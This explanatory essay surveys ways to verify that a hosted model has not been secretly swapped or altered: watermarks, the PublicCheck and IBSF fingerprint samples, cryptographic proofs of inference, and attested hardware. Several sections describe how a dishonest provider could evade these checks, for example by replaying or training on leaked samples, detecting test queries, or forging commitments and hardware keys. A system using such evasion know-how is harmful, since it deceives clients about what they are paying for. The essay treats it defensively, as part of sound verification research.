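*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a watermark whose secret is given to a trusted authority. The model's owner signs a short text with the owner's identity and the time. A fixed procedure turns the signature into a small black-and-white pattern, a position for it in the image, and a label. The owner trains the model from the start to ignore the pattern, but to return that label when the pattern's black and white are swapped.

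To prove ownership, the owner gives the signature to the authority. The authority checks it against the owner's public key, recreates the pattern and tests the model. It accepts the claim if the model responds as expected to both versions more than 80% of the time. The signature ties the pattern to a particular owner, so a stranger who finds an odd behaviour in the model can't claim to have put it there.

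This depends on the authority keeping the pattern secret. If the pattern leaked, a little extra training would be enough to remove the mark. For checks by parties the owner doesn't trust, Li and colleagues propose training several watermarks into the model and revealing only one, so the owner has others left if someone destroys that one. They call this public verification, but it is closer to the first suggestion of Adi and colleagues, since the owner decides when to reveal a watermark and has a limited supply.

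Li and colleagues also tested how easily someone could add a second watermark to a model that already had one. Using 5,000 of the original training images, they succeeded with models watermarked by Adi and colleagues' method on all four tasks they tried. On one common image dataset, the model returned the new watermark's labels 98% of the time, and its normal accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.0%. A provider that wanted to plant its own watermark and present it to clients as the developer's would probably find it about as easy.

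One research team found that, with its own design, adding a second watermark ruined the model's normal accuracy, and restoring it took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch. This protects an owner from a rival claim, but not a client from a counterfeit key, which a provider can make without training anything.

The same arrangement could work for integrity. A developer could give some of its secret samples to an auditor, who would test the service and report to clients. Fingerprint samples suit this better than watermarks because the developer can make new ones as long as it has the original model. Clients would still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have less to gain than the provider or the developer from hiding a bad result.

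### The thief wants a failure and the provider wants a pass

These ownership schemes can't simply be reused to check integrity, because a thief wants an ownership test to fail so that nobody can connect the stolen model to its owner, while a dishonest provider wants an integrity test to pass so that nobody notices the change.

When Adi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model still gave the chosen label to every trigger image. A developer checking integrity with those images would have missed the change.

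Integrity samples are poor at proving ownership. *CREDIT* (2026), a study of how to identify stolen models, adapted MiSentry to recognise copies that a thief had trained on the original model's answers. On a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, MiSentry scored between 47 and 61 on four network designs.

Because of this reversal, secrecy matters even more for integrity than for ownership. A thief who learns the trigger set still has to retrain the model to remove the watermark, and risks damaging the model, but a provider that learns the integrity samples can keep the altered model and return the right answers for those samples.

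### The developer's word

A private test gives the developer good evidence, but the client gets only the developer's statement that the model is intact. The client can't repeat the test or see how many samples the developer used. If the developer says nothing, the client can't tell whether the last check passed or never took place.

The developer could send its samples and their expected labels directly to clients, who would query the service and look for differences. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) propose this in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, for samples made without reading the model's parameters. Direct delivery prevents the provider from forging the key on the way. But the client has to trust that the developer recorded the original model's answers honestly, and the samples are no longer secret, because the provider could sign up as a client and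 ask for a set.

A defender of private tests can reply that the developer has its reputation at stake, because clients are likely to blame it when an altered version of its model misreads a stop sign or gives poor answers. If the developer pays for hosting, a provider that secretly runs a smaller model is cheating the developer too. For most purposes, a client who already trusts the developer to have trained a sound model takes on little extra risk by trusting it to check the hosted copy.

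This is a fair reply when the developer and the provider are separate companies with different interests. It is weak when one company does both jobs, as many sellers of language models do. Such a company can replace its own model with a cheaper version, and it would learn nothing new by running its private test.

Even when the developer and the provider are separate companies, a developer concerned about its reputation has more reason to check the model than to publish what it finds. If it discovers that the provider has been serving an altered model for six months, it will want the original restored, but it may not want to tell every client that their answers during that time came from the wrong model.

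## The case for tests that any client can run

A client who can test the service directly doesn't have to rely on the developer to run a check or to publish an embarrassing result. Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck for such clients, and their argument for it is mainly about incentives. When a provider alters a model, the clients get the wrong answers, while the provider profits from passing its own check. A public test also spares the developer from maintaining a verification service for clients for as long as anyone sells access to the model, and it lets a model agent check a model it resells but can't inspect.

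A client's test also checks the model that answers that client's own queries. This matters because a provider can send different customers' queries to different models, for instance by serving the original to most accounts and a cheaper copy to the rest. A developer's test covers only the developer's account, so it can miss a copy served to other customers.

Many small tests can also add up to a strong one. If 20 clients each send a single sample that has a 30% chance of exposing the altered model, the chance that none of them sees a mismatch is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. This helps only if clients tell one another when they see a mismatch.

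The main argument against tests that any client can run is that the provider can also become a client and collect samples. Much of PublicCheck's design is meant to make that harmless.

### Three requirements for public samples

Wang and colleagues require the samples to be cheap to make, natural in appearance and resistant to counterfeiting.

The resources needed to produce samples matter because each client needs its own samples and can use each one only once. After a client sends a sample, the provider has a copy and can prepare the right answer in case the same sample comes back. This is known as a replay attack.

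The tests are meant to look natural, so that the provider cannot tell them from ordinary queries and has to answer both with the same model. Wang and colleagues found that their samples were hard to recognise, though Hoque and colleagues later built detectors that did much better.

The independent server issues the keys, so the provider cannot issue its own. Resistance to counterfeiting here therefore refers only to the remaining danger that the provider collects genuine samples and trains the altered model to answer them, and others like them, correctly. To prevent this, the server has to choose samples randomly enough that the provider can learn little about new ones from old ones.

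Wang and colleagues judge that sensitive samples and trained-in watermarks fail all three requirements.

### How the server makes a sample

The developer sends the independent server the original model and an encrypted sample of data similar to the model's training data. The model agent receives the decryption key and decides when the server starts work. The server then uses the data to train an autoencoder, which it has to do only once per model.

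An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder, $En$, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder, $De$, rebuilds the image from the code. Earlier methods changed an image's pixels directly, but a small change to the code produces an image with, say, a slightly different texture or colour. For handwritten digits, the code can be as short as 20 numbers. For faces, Wang and colleagues used one code for shape and style and another for texture and colour, and altered only the second.

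The server makes each sample in four steps:

1. It picks an image $x$ and computes its latent code, $z = En(x)$.
2. It looks for the smallest change to the code that makes the original model $f$ give a different label, so that $f(De(z+\Delta z)) \neq f(De(z))$. Call this change $\mu$.
3. It draws new changes at random from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, and decodes each one into an image.
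4. It discards images that look too unlike real ones, picks one of the rest at random, and records the original model's label for it.

The second step doesn't require access to the model's parameters. The server measures the gap between the model's score for the current label $y$ and its score for the strongest rival:

$$\max\left(0,\; \log f_y - \max_{c \neq y} \log f_c\right).$$

The gap reaches zero where the label is about to switch. The server tries random changes to the code and moves in the direction of those that narrow the gap, usually for fewer than 100 rounds. It can therefore make samples even if it receives the model as a program that it can run but not open.

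Suppose a single number in the latent code controls an animal's fur, and the original model's label switches from "cat" to "dog" when the number reaches 0.80. If someone alters the model so that the switch comes at 0.83, any sample between 0.80 and 0.83 gets a different label. If the server draws samples around 0.80 with a spread of 0.05, about 23% fall in that range, but with a spread of 0.50 only about 2% do. Half the samples fall below 0.80, and those would reveal a boundary that had moved the other way.

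In the last step, the server uses LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to them. The server takes about ten real images from each class and calculates the average distance between pairs. It keeps a candidate only if the candidate's distance from each of the real images in its class is below that average. About a quarter of the candidates pass. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar filter to sensitive samples, only 1% passed.

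To check the service, a client gets a few samples and their labels from the server, then looks for any mismatch between the labels and the provider's answers. Each query takes less than 0.2 seconds, so five take less than a second.

### How well the samples work

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and in a hundred (CIFAR-100), and faces that the model sorted by gender (FFHQ). They altered the models with three backdoor attacks, each of which worked more than 95% of the time when the trigger was present. They also pruned the models for digits, ten-class photographs and faces, removing 15% to 24% of the connections, which changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The checker saw only the top label that each model gave an image.

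The spread $\sigma$, which is 0.05 by default, affects both the share of altered models that the samples expose and the time a graphics processor (GPU) takes to make a sample.

| Spread $\sigma$ | Detection, 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | Samples needed for 100% | Seconds per sample, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per sample, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 44.4 |
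| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 5 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 7 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Randomly chosen images exposed the backdoored models only 10% to 20% of the time. Models with more classes were easier to check. A single sample exposed a backdoor in the hundred-class model more than 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the ten-class model. Wang and colleagues explain that more classes make the decision boundary more complicated, which gives the server more places to put samples.

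The method also worked with less data. When the server had reference images from only one class, it needed seven samples instead of five to reach 100% detection. Training the autoencoder on a quarter of the usual data lowered detection by no more than 2 percentage points. The rebuilt images were noticeably worse, however, until Wang and colleagues added a correction.

The most direct comparison with a private test used a pruned CIFAR-10 model. Two PublicCheck samples detected the pruning 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. The two methods did about equally well on backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that sensitive samples do worse on pruned models because the search for them relies on gradients and active neurons, while pruning removes the connections that matter least by similar measures. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

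PublicCheck's perfect scores are a good result for a method that never reads the model's parameters, but they apply to a narrow set of alterations. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested PublicCheck against a wider set, with ten altered models for each attack. With five samples, PublicCheck sometimes missed attacks that change the model very little, such as one meant to make it misread a single chosen image.

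Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for this attack imply that a single PublicCheck sample detects it about 28% of the time. At that rate, five independent samples would miss about one altered model in five. Hoque and colleagues found a similar average flip rate, 29%, for a different mix of alterations. To protect clients against unknown changes, a server should therefore hand out about 13 samples per check instead of five.

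### What a sample costs

According to Wang and colleagues, making one sensitive sample for a face classifier takes about 369 seconds, compared with about 1 second for a PublicCheck sample. The 1-second figure is for the widest spread, which gives the weakest samples. At the default spread, a PublicCheck face sample takes 9.1 seconds, which is still about 40 times faster than a sensitive sample. Most of the 369 seconds comes from keeping only ten of every 100 candidates. Making one candidate without selection takes around 30 seconds.

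The widest spread may still be the least work for a server, because a client can make up for weak samples by using more of them. If the detection rates in the table hold for faces, nine samples at the widest spread take about 11 seconds to make, while five at the default take about 46, though the client has to send four more queries.

When Bai and colleagues timed both methods on a single GPU, the gap was much smaller. For CIFAR-10, a PublicCheck sample took about 0.7 seconds and a sensitive sample took 1.3 to 3.7 seconds, depending on the model. For ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes, PublicCheck took 5 to 18 seconds and sensitive samples took 73 to 193. PublicCheck was therefore between 2 and 16 times faster. Bai and colleagues also noticed flaws in the larger pictures, such as a wolf with distorted eyes, where the autoencoder had failed to rebuild the image cleanly.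 Gao and colleagues point out that autoencoders of this kind also make it hard to keep samples at a steady distance from the boundary.

Bai and colleagues' own method, IBSF, was faster than either. It uses the model's parameters to shift the pixels of a real image until several classes are almost equally likely. A PublicCheck sample usually lies between two classes, so a shift in the boundary can change its label in only a few ways. A sample where ten classes meet has more neighbouring classes, so its label changes more easily. On CIFAR-10, moving from two classes to ten raised the one-sample detection rate for the single-image attack from 35.7% to 65.2%.

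Bai and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Let $y_i$ be the probability that the original model gives to class $i$. If an alteration is equally likely to shift the boundary in any direction, their measure of expected sensitivity becomes the entropy of the probabilities:

$$S(x) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i.$$

For $k$ equally likely classes this is $\log k$, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. But the formula would give the same values for an unaltered model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an alteration. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

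An IBSF sample for CIFAR-10 took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, less than a PublicCheck sample on the same machine. Why, then, should a public test avoid reading the parameters? Wang and colleagues answer that agents often have only a sealed copy of the model, and that some models have no gradients to read. Bai and colleagues reply that someone with full access can always make the samples and pass them to whoever distributes them. Their argument seems stronger when the developer will help, since clients then need black-box access only to send the samples. If the developer won't help, an agent with a sealed copy still needs something like PublicCheck.

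### What a leaked sample teaches the provider

Wang and colleagues assumed that some samples would reach the provider and tested what it could do with them. They gave an attacker up to 2,000 correctly labeled samples per class. The attacker added them to the training data of a compressed model, hoping the model would learn to answer future samples correctly. The server then made new samples and ran the usual test.

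After training on 1,000 sensitive samples per class, the altered model passed more than 80% of new ones, which made them no better than ordinary images at detecting the alteration. For PublicCheck, the figure was under 2%. In another test, the attacker stole the server's data, trained its own autoencoder and used it to make 2,000 imitation samples. This defeated fewer than 1% of PublicCheck's samples.

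Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. Changes of 0.01 and 0.02 to the same latent code can produce two nearly identical pictures with different labels. A model that trains on many such pictures gets contradictory labels along a wide stretch of the boundary and learns little from them. Sensitive samples follow a more regular pattern, which the altered model can learn.

The two percentages probably don't measure the same thing. A single PublicCheck sample misses about 40% of altered models at the default spread, so an altered model passes many samples without any special training. The 2% must then refer to the extra samples it learned to pass, while the 80% for sensitive samples appears to be the total. PublicCheck still performs better, but by less than the gap between 2% and 80%.

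In a similar experiment, Bai and colleagues trained altered models to keep the right labels on 1,000 leaked IBSF samples. Detection with the leaked samples fell to zero, while detection with new ones fell by only about 10%. This supports the main idea behind single-use samples, because the leak did little to reduce the usefulness of samples that hadn't leaked.

### Supplying 100,000 clients

Using each sample only once means the server has to keep making more. Suppose 100,000 clients each want one check with five samples, and each sample takes 2 seconds to make at the default spread. Making all 500,000 samples would take a single GPU a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Twelve GPUs could finish in a day.

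The estimate changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | GPU time for one check by each of 100,000 clients |
|---|---|
| Five PublicCheck samples at 2 seconds each | 11.6 days |
| Thirteen samples, to allow for a detection rate of 30% per sample | 30 days |
| Five samples for a face classifier at 9.1 seconds each | 53 days |
| Five sensitive samples at 369 seconds each | Nearly 6 years |

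Wang and colleagues mention a limit of ten checks a day per client. If all 100,000 clients used their full allowance, the server would need about 116 GPUs running constantly. Few clients would check that often, and a provider with 100,000 paying customers presumably runs far more hardware, so the cost shouldn't rule out a public test. A small developer with many occasional users may still find it hard to justify.

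The server could save money by giving the same samples to several clients. Wang and colleagues describe using a sample "once per user", which might allow this. But if the provider recognises a sample, perhaps because it received the same one through its own account, it can answer correctly every time after that. It is therefore safer to give each sample to only one client.

### How public the test is

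A client who uses PublicCheck doesn't have to take the provider's word, but does have to trust the server that hands out the test samples. A server working with the provider could hand out only samples that the altered model passes. PublicCheck assumes this won't happen, and Bai and colleagues likewise assume a trustworthy third party to store and distribute their samples.

Trusting an independent server can still be better than trusting the provider. The server's operator doesn't save money when the provider runs a cheaper model, and its business depends on a reputation for honest tests. Clients could also take samples from two servers run by different companies, in which case only one of them has to be honest. But the developer would then have to give both companies a full copy of its model, and each copy could be stolen. Developers who guard their models closely may refuse to give a copy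 to even one.

The server has to start with the right model. Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who makes samples through black-box access can't verify the copy they are querying, so an attacker may already have altered it. Unlike an API client, a server that receives the model's files from the developer can check the developer's signature on them before making samples.

The agent is a weaker point because, under PublicCheck, it decides when the server starts generating samples but also earns money by selling access to the model. An agent that suspects a problem might prefer not to start the process. The developer could avoid this by letting clients request samples without the agent's approval.

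The samples are also available only to paying API customers. A prospective customer therefore can't test the service before paying, and a journalist or regulator would have to become a customer to test it. Wang and colleagues want this restriction because it limits how many samples an attacker can collect.

The daily allowance of samples is unlikely to limit the provider much. At five samples per check and ten checks a day, one account can collect 50 samples daily. The leaked-sample test with 1,000 samples for each of ten classes would require 10,000 samples, which would take one account 200 days or 200 accounts one day. If the allowance depends on how much API access a client has bought, a provider that sells the access can open those accounts at almost no cost. The server would do better to charge for samples separately and check who its customers are.

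### When an honest update fails the test

PublicCheck tests whether the served model is the one the server used to make the samples, not whether it performs well. Wang and colleagues retrained models with the same design and data but different random starting values, and five samples were enough to tell them apart every time. A provider that replaced a model with an equally good one would fail the test, as it should if the clients had paid for a particular model.

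The same strictness causes false alarms when the developer releases an improved version, because every sample made from the old model may now give a mismatch. A client who collected samples the day before will think the provider has cheated. The server has to discard its samples and generate new ones, which takes another 11.6 days of GPU time in the example above. If the provider updates its machines a few at a time, both versions may answer queries for a while, and neither set of samples will work reliably.

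A developer running a private test knows when the model has been updated, but clients don't. Each batch of samples therefore needs an expiry date as well as a version name, and the developer should announce new versions before they go live. Clients also need to know which version the provider claims to be serving. Otherwise a provider could explain away any mismatch by saying it had just updated the model.

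Rare errors also matter more when many people run the test. Wang and colleagues report no false alarms in their experiments. But suppose that a small difference in the provider's hardware changes the label of one sample in a thousand. Then about 0.5% of clients testing five samples would see a mismatch, or roughly 500 out of 100,000. If each of them repeated the test with five new samples and complained only after a second mismatch, the number of false complaints would fall to two or three. Requiring a second mismatch would also weaken detection. If each sample had a 30% chance of exposing an altered model, the model would fail one test with 83% probability, but both with only 69%.

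Semi-fragile samples, which do not flag harmless changes, would also reduce false complaints. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues describe a way to make them in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, but Gao and colleagues say it is hard to find settings that separate harmless from harmful changes in every situation. Clients would also have to trust whoever decided which changes were harmless.

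## The case for cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Developer-held tests and PublicCheck both depend on keeping the test inputs secret, and they show only how the service answered those inputs.

A check that doesn't depend on secrets would have to cover the answers the client receives and work even when the provider knows everything the client knows. The provider could attach evidence to each answer, either a mathematical proof that the developer's model produced it or a signed statement from the processor about the model it loaded. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving language-model answers and favors proofs because anyone can check one at any later time, without holding the model or trusting a chip maker.

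### How a proof is tied to an answer

The developer first publishes a commitment to the parameters, often using a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the developer hashes each piece of the parameters, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which is the commitment. Anyone who holds the parameters can later open one piece by revealing it along with the few other hashes needed to recompute the commitment.

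Let $W$ be the parameters, $C_W$ the commitment to them, $x$ the client's input, $y$ the answer and $r$ the random seed that the model uses to choose its words. The check then goes as follows:

1. The developer publishes $C_W$.
2. The client sends $x$ and a fresh random number, which fixes $r$.
3. The provider returns $y$ and a proof that $y = F(W, x, r)$ for the parameters $W$ behind $C_W$, where $F$ is the model's computation.
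4. The client runs a public verification program on $C_W$, $x$, $y$, the random number and the proof.

The client's random number stops the provider from trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Solberg also includes the rule for when a reply ends, because otherwise the provider could cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof.

A proof system is sound if a provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted, however it cheats. Solberg puts the chance for *Sable* at $2^{-103}$ per attempt, about 1 in $10^{31}$, including an allowance for extra computing work that the protocol requires. By comparison, ten good fingerprint samples miss about 3% of altered models.

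A developer that keeps its parameters secret also needs the proof to be zero-knowledge, so that the checker learns only that the statement is true. *Sable* is sound but not zero-knowledge. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that a developer calculated a published fingerprint correctly from hidden parameters.

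### Checking a billion terms in 30 rounds

A client can check a proof without repeating the whole computation because most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum. The sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use, lets a provider prove a very large sum in a few short steps. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = c,$$

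where $g$ is a polynomial. The provider sends a short polynomial $g_1(X)$, which should be the same sum with the first variable left open. The checker confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = c$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the provider to prove that the rest of the sum equals $g_1(r_1)$. They repeat this for each variable until only one value of $g$ is left, and the provider opens its commitments to prove that value.

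If $c$ is false, the provider must send a false polynomial to pass the first step. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at most at $d$ points, so a random $r_1$ will almost certainly expose the difference. Over all $n$ rounds, the provider's chance of escaping detection is at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the checker can choose from. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. With $d=2$ and $2^{124}$ possible values, the chance is below $2^{-118}$.

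In practice, the provider calculates the "random" numbers by hashing its own messages, as the owner does in Adi and colleagues' scheme. This lets the provider produce the proof alone and anyone check it later. For steps that aren't sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, the provider proves that each result appears in a fixed table.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Qu, Sun and colleagues (*zkGPT*) generated proofs for the answers of GPT-2, a language model small by today's standards but far more complex than the formulas Parno and colleagues could handle. The largest model in the table below has 400 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in their survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, that such figures aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, number formats and security levels.

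| System | Model | What the provider proves | Proving time | Weights hidden | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One short pass | 21.8 seconds, without a GPU | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No | Solberg |
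| Sable | The same | A sequence of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | One new token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds | Yes | *Maverick* (2026) |

*Sable* is about 17 times faster per token (a word or part of a word) than zkLLM on a model two and a half times as large, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which is close to *Sable*'s 44, but the only source is the company's own blog.

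Older estimates overstate how long proofs take. A single pass can cover the prompt and the whole reply, as it does in *Sable*, so zkLLM would take about 13 minutes to prove a 2,000-token reply. A developer also needs to commit to fixed parameters only once. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that instead multiplies the time for a full pass by the number of tokens, which gives 18 days for the proof plus 23 days for commitments.

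FlashProve comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Solberg, each proof normally covers one new token, and an optional setting covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test. By Solberg's figures, FlashProve takes about 9 seconds per prompt in batches of 24, compared with 58.8 seconds for a single prompt. Checking a proof takes about 21 seconds, which would be awkward in a live conversation.

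*Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Its proofs for the three models Solberg tested are 106 to 477 MiB, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for auditors rather than ordinary clients.

A provider could reduce the cost by proving only some answers. Suppose that after receiving each answer, a client has a 1% chance of asking for a proof of it. If a proof costs 50 times as much as an answer, the proofs would add about half to the provider's computing bill. A provider that always used an altered model would have a 99% chance of being asked for at least one proof within 459 answers, and it couldn't produce a valid one. This works only if the client treats a refusal as a failure, since a provider can always decline to give a proof.

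### The model has to change before anyone can prove it

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round during calculations. The same model can give slightly different results depending on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once. A proof needs a computation with one exact result, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies exactly how to round at every step.

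The whole-number version is less accurate than the 16-bit model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher, while an ordinary 8-bit version's is only 0.7% higher. Task results were closer for two newer Qwen models, whose whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

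A provider that wants to use *Sable* therefore has to serve a quantized model. This preserves integrity only if the developer has released that version and clients have agreed to pay for it. If the provider quantizes the model itself, it can prove every answer while serving a model the developer never approved.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion by proving answers from models as providers already run them, while keeping the parameters and any hidden instructions secret. Song reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450.2 seconds. The argument that these proofs are zero-knowledge is still incomplete, so it's too early to rely on them to protect a commercial model.

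The proofs in *Sable* are not zero-knowledge, so they gradually reveal the model's parameters. The commitment covers an encoded copy of the parameters that is twice as long as the original, and any half of that copy is enough to recover them. Each proof reveals 153 of the roughly 4.2 million pieces in each column. After about 19,000 proofs, a client would have half the pieces and could reconstruct the model. This doesn't matter for a model anyone can download, but it would expose a secret model that a company sells access to.

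### A lighter check along random paths

A provider can avoid most of the work of proving a computation by proving only a small, random part of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a protocol. The client starts with a published commitment to the model's parameters. The provider computes an answer, records every neuron's activation (its output), and sends the client a commitment to that record.

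Only then does the client send a random number, which selects a path from one output neuron back to the input, through one neuron in each layer. For every neuron $j$ on the path, the provider opens its activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ that feed into it and the weights $w_{ij}$ between them. The client checks that

$$a_j = \phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the network's fixed non-linear function. The weights come from the published commitment, so activations from a different model shouldn't fit them.

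Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons chosen at random. They found that similar models often differ noticeably only in later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually miss the difference. Checking a path instead helps because every path includes the later layers.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to make a full proof on the same machine. Checking took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, mainly because it contains the weights and activations along the path. These reveal part of the model, so the protocol isn't zero-knowledge.

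The client gets much less certainty in return. Anchuri and colleagues formally argue for "other-model soundness", in which the provider runs a different model and honestly records what that model did. They also assume that the two models' outputs differ enough. In their language-model experiment, they compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and found measurable differences on every path they tested. They leave the protocol's security on quantized models to future work. Rounding errors could help a cheating provider avoid detection, and compressing the model is one of the most obvious ways to save money.

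A provider could also invent the record. Anchuri and colleagues tried this for Llama-2-7B by adjusting the activations step by step, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. Those results cover only the attacks they tried. If a provider could confine its cheating to one neuron in a layer of $N$, each path would have at most a $1/N$ chance of detecting it. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need about 18,900 paths for a 99% chance of detection. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 64 GB.

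The client also has to take part, because the provider mustn't know the path before it commits to the record. A client can't use a saved exchange to convince someone else later, because the client and provider could have agreed on the path beforehand. Anchuri and colleagues consider the protocol best suited to audits, where a checker can send many queries, and to providers that would face a heavy penalty if caught.

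### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that keeps the owner of the machine from reading or changing what runs inside it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded. The chipmaker puts a signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the protected software starts, the processor measures it by hashing the code, then signs the result. The client checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and the measurement against a value the developer has published.

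*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains how to extend this to a language model. The main processor measures the operating system's core and start-up files, which include a small program that checks the rest of the disk. A secure channel brings the GPU into the protected area. The software that runs the model then hashes the parameters and compares the result with the expected hash. This software also creates its own encryption key, so clients know they are connected to the protected program and not to something the provider has put in front of it.

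Unlike a signature check in PyTorch, this check can't be removed unnoticed, because removing it would change the software's measurement and the client would see a report that didn't match the published value. Clients can rely on this only if they can inspect the software, so Cai and colleagues want it to be open source, though the parameters can stay private.

Attestation costs far less than a proof. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection:

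| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

The second row matters most to a provider because it serves many clients at once and charges by the token. The experiment covers one fairly small model on one GPU, so the loss could differ for a model that needs several GPUs.

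Cai and colleagues found that no software test worked reliably against a determined provider, and concluded that attested hardware was the strongest defence against substitution. They see adoption as the main obstacle. A provider must have suitable processors, set up the protected software and agree to give clients the attestation reports, and someone must publish the correct hashes. A provider that profits from substitution has little reason to do any of this unless clients demand it or switch providers.

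### How counterfeiting returns

Neither method helps a client who gets the reference from the provider. A provider can commit to the parameters $W'$ of an altered model and publish $C_{W'}$ as the official commitment, just as it could publish a false hash code. Every proof it then makes is valid, because the altered model did produce the answers.

Solberg therefore insists that the server never supply the commitment. *Sable* also requires a published hash of everything outside the parameters, including the tables for the non-linear steps, because a provider that chose the tables could change the model without changing its weights. The client must also see the full text given to the model, or the provider could add hidden instructions and prove the answer to a different question.

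Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from the downloaded files, but clients have to trust the developer when the model is secret. A developer that is also the provider could commit to a cheaper model from the first day, and clients couldn't tell. Cai and colleagues face the same problem with attested hardware. They suggest requiring a secret model's name to always refer to the same hash. A client could then detect a later substitution, but not one made before the first hash appeared.

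Attested hardware also fails if someone extracts a chip's signing key, because they can then sign a report for the original model while running something else. In October 2025, researchers reported that they had extracted such keys from current Intel and AMD server processors by physical means. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent physical attacks. Such attacks are a greater concern here than with an outside attacker, because the provider under suspicion often has the machine in its own building.

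| | Proof of inference | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the client must trust | Whoever publishes the commitment | Whoever publishes the expected measurement, the chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
| Cost per query | 41 to 50 times the cost of the answer for *Sable* | About 3% of throughput on a busy server, and 15% with one request at a time |
| Whether the weights stay secret | Yes with a zero-knowledge proof such as FlashProve's, no with *Sable* | Yes, since clients see only hashes |
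| What remains forgeable | The commitment, if it comes from the provider | The expected measurement, if it comes from the provider, and any report, if someone extracts the signing key |

Attested hardware is more practical for everyday use because few clients would pay 40 times as much for an answer with a proof. It suits a client who worries more that a provider will quietly cut costs than that it will attack its own processors. Proofs make more sense for auditors and for disputes over important answers, because owning the machine doesn't help a provider fake a proof. A provider could offer both by attesting every answer and proving the few that a client selects afterwards.

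## What a set of matching answers proves

A client whose provider offers neither proofs nor attestation has to rely on test inputs. If the client sends ten genuine samples and all ten answers match, it knows that whatever answered agreed with the original model on those samples. This is evidence about the served model only if the provider couldn't recognise the tests and answer them from a saved copy of the original.

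Two studies have tested whether PublicCheck's samples can be picked out. Wang and colleagues found this almost impossible, but Hoque and colleagues, in a later preprint, picked out nearly all of them.

### PublicCheck's tests of its own samples

Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker from their leaked-sample test a fifth of the original training data, and tried several ways of separating test samples from ordinary images. The model was about equally confident in its answers to both, and standard measures of visual similarity didn't separate them either.

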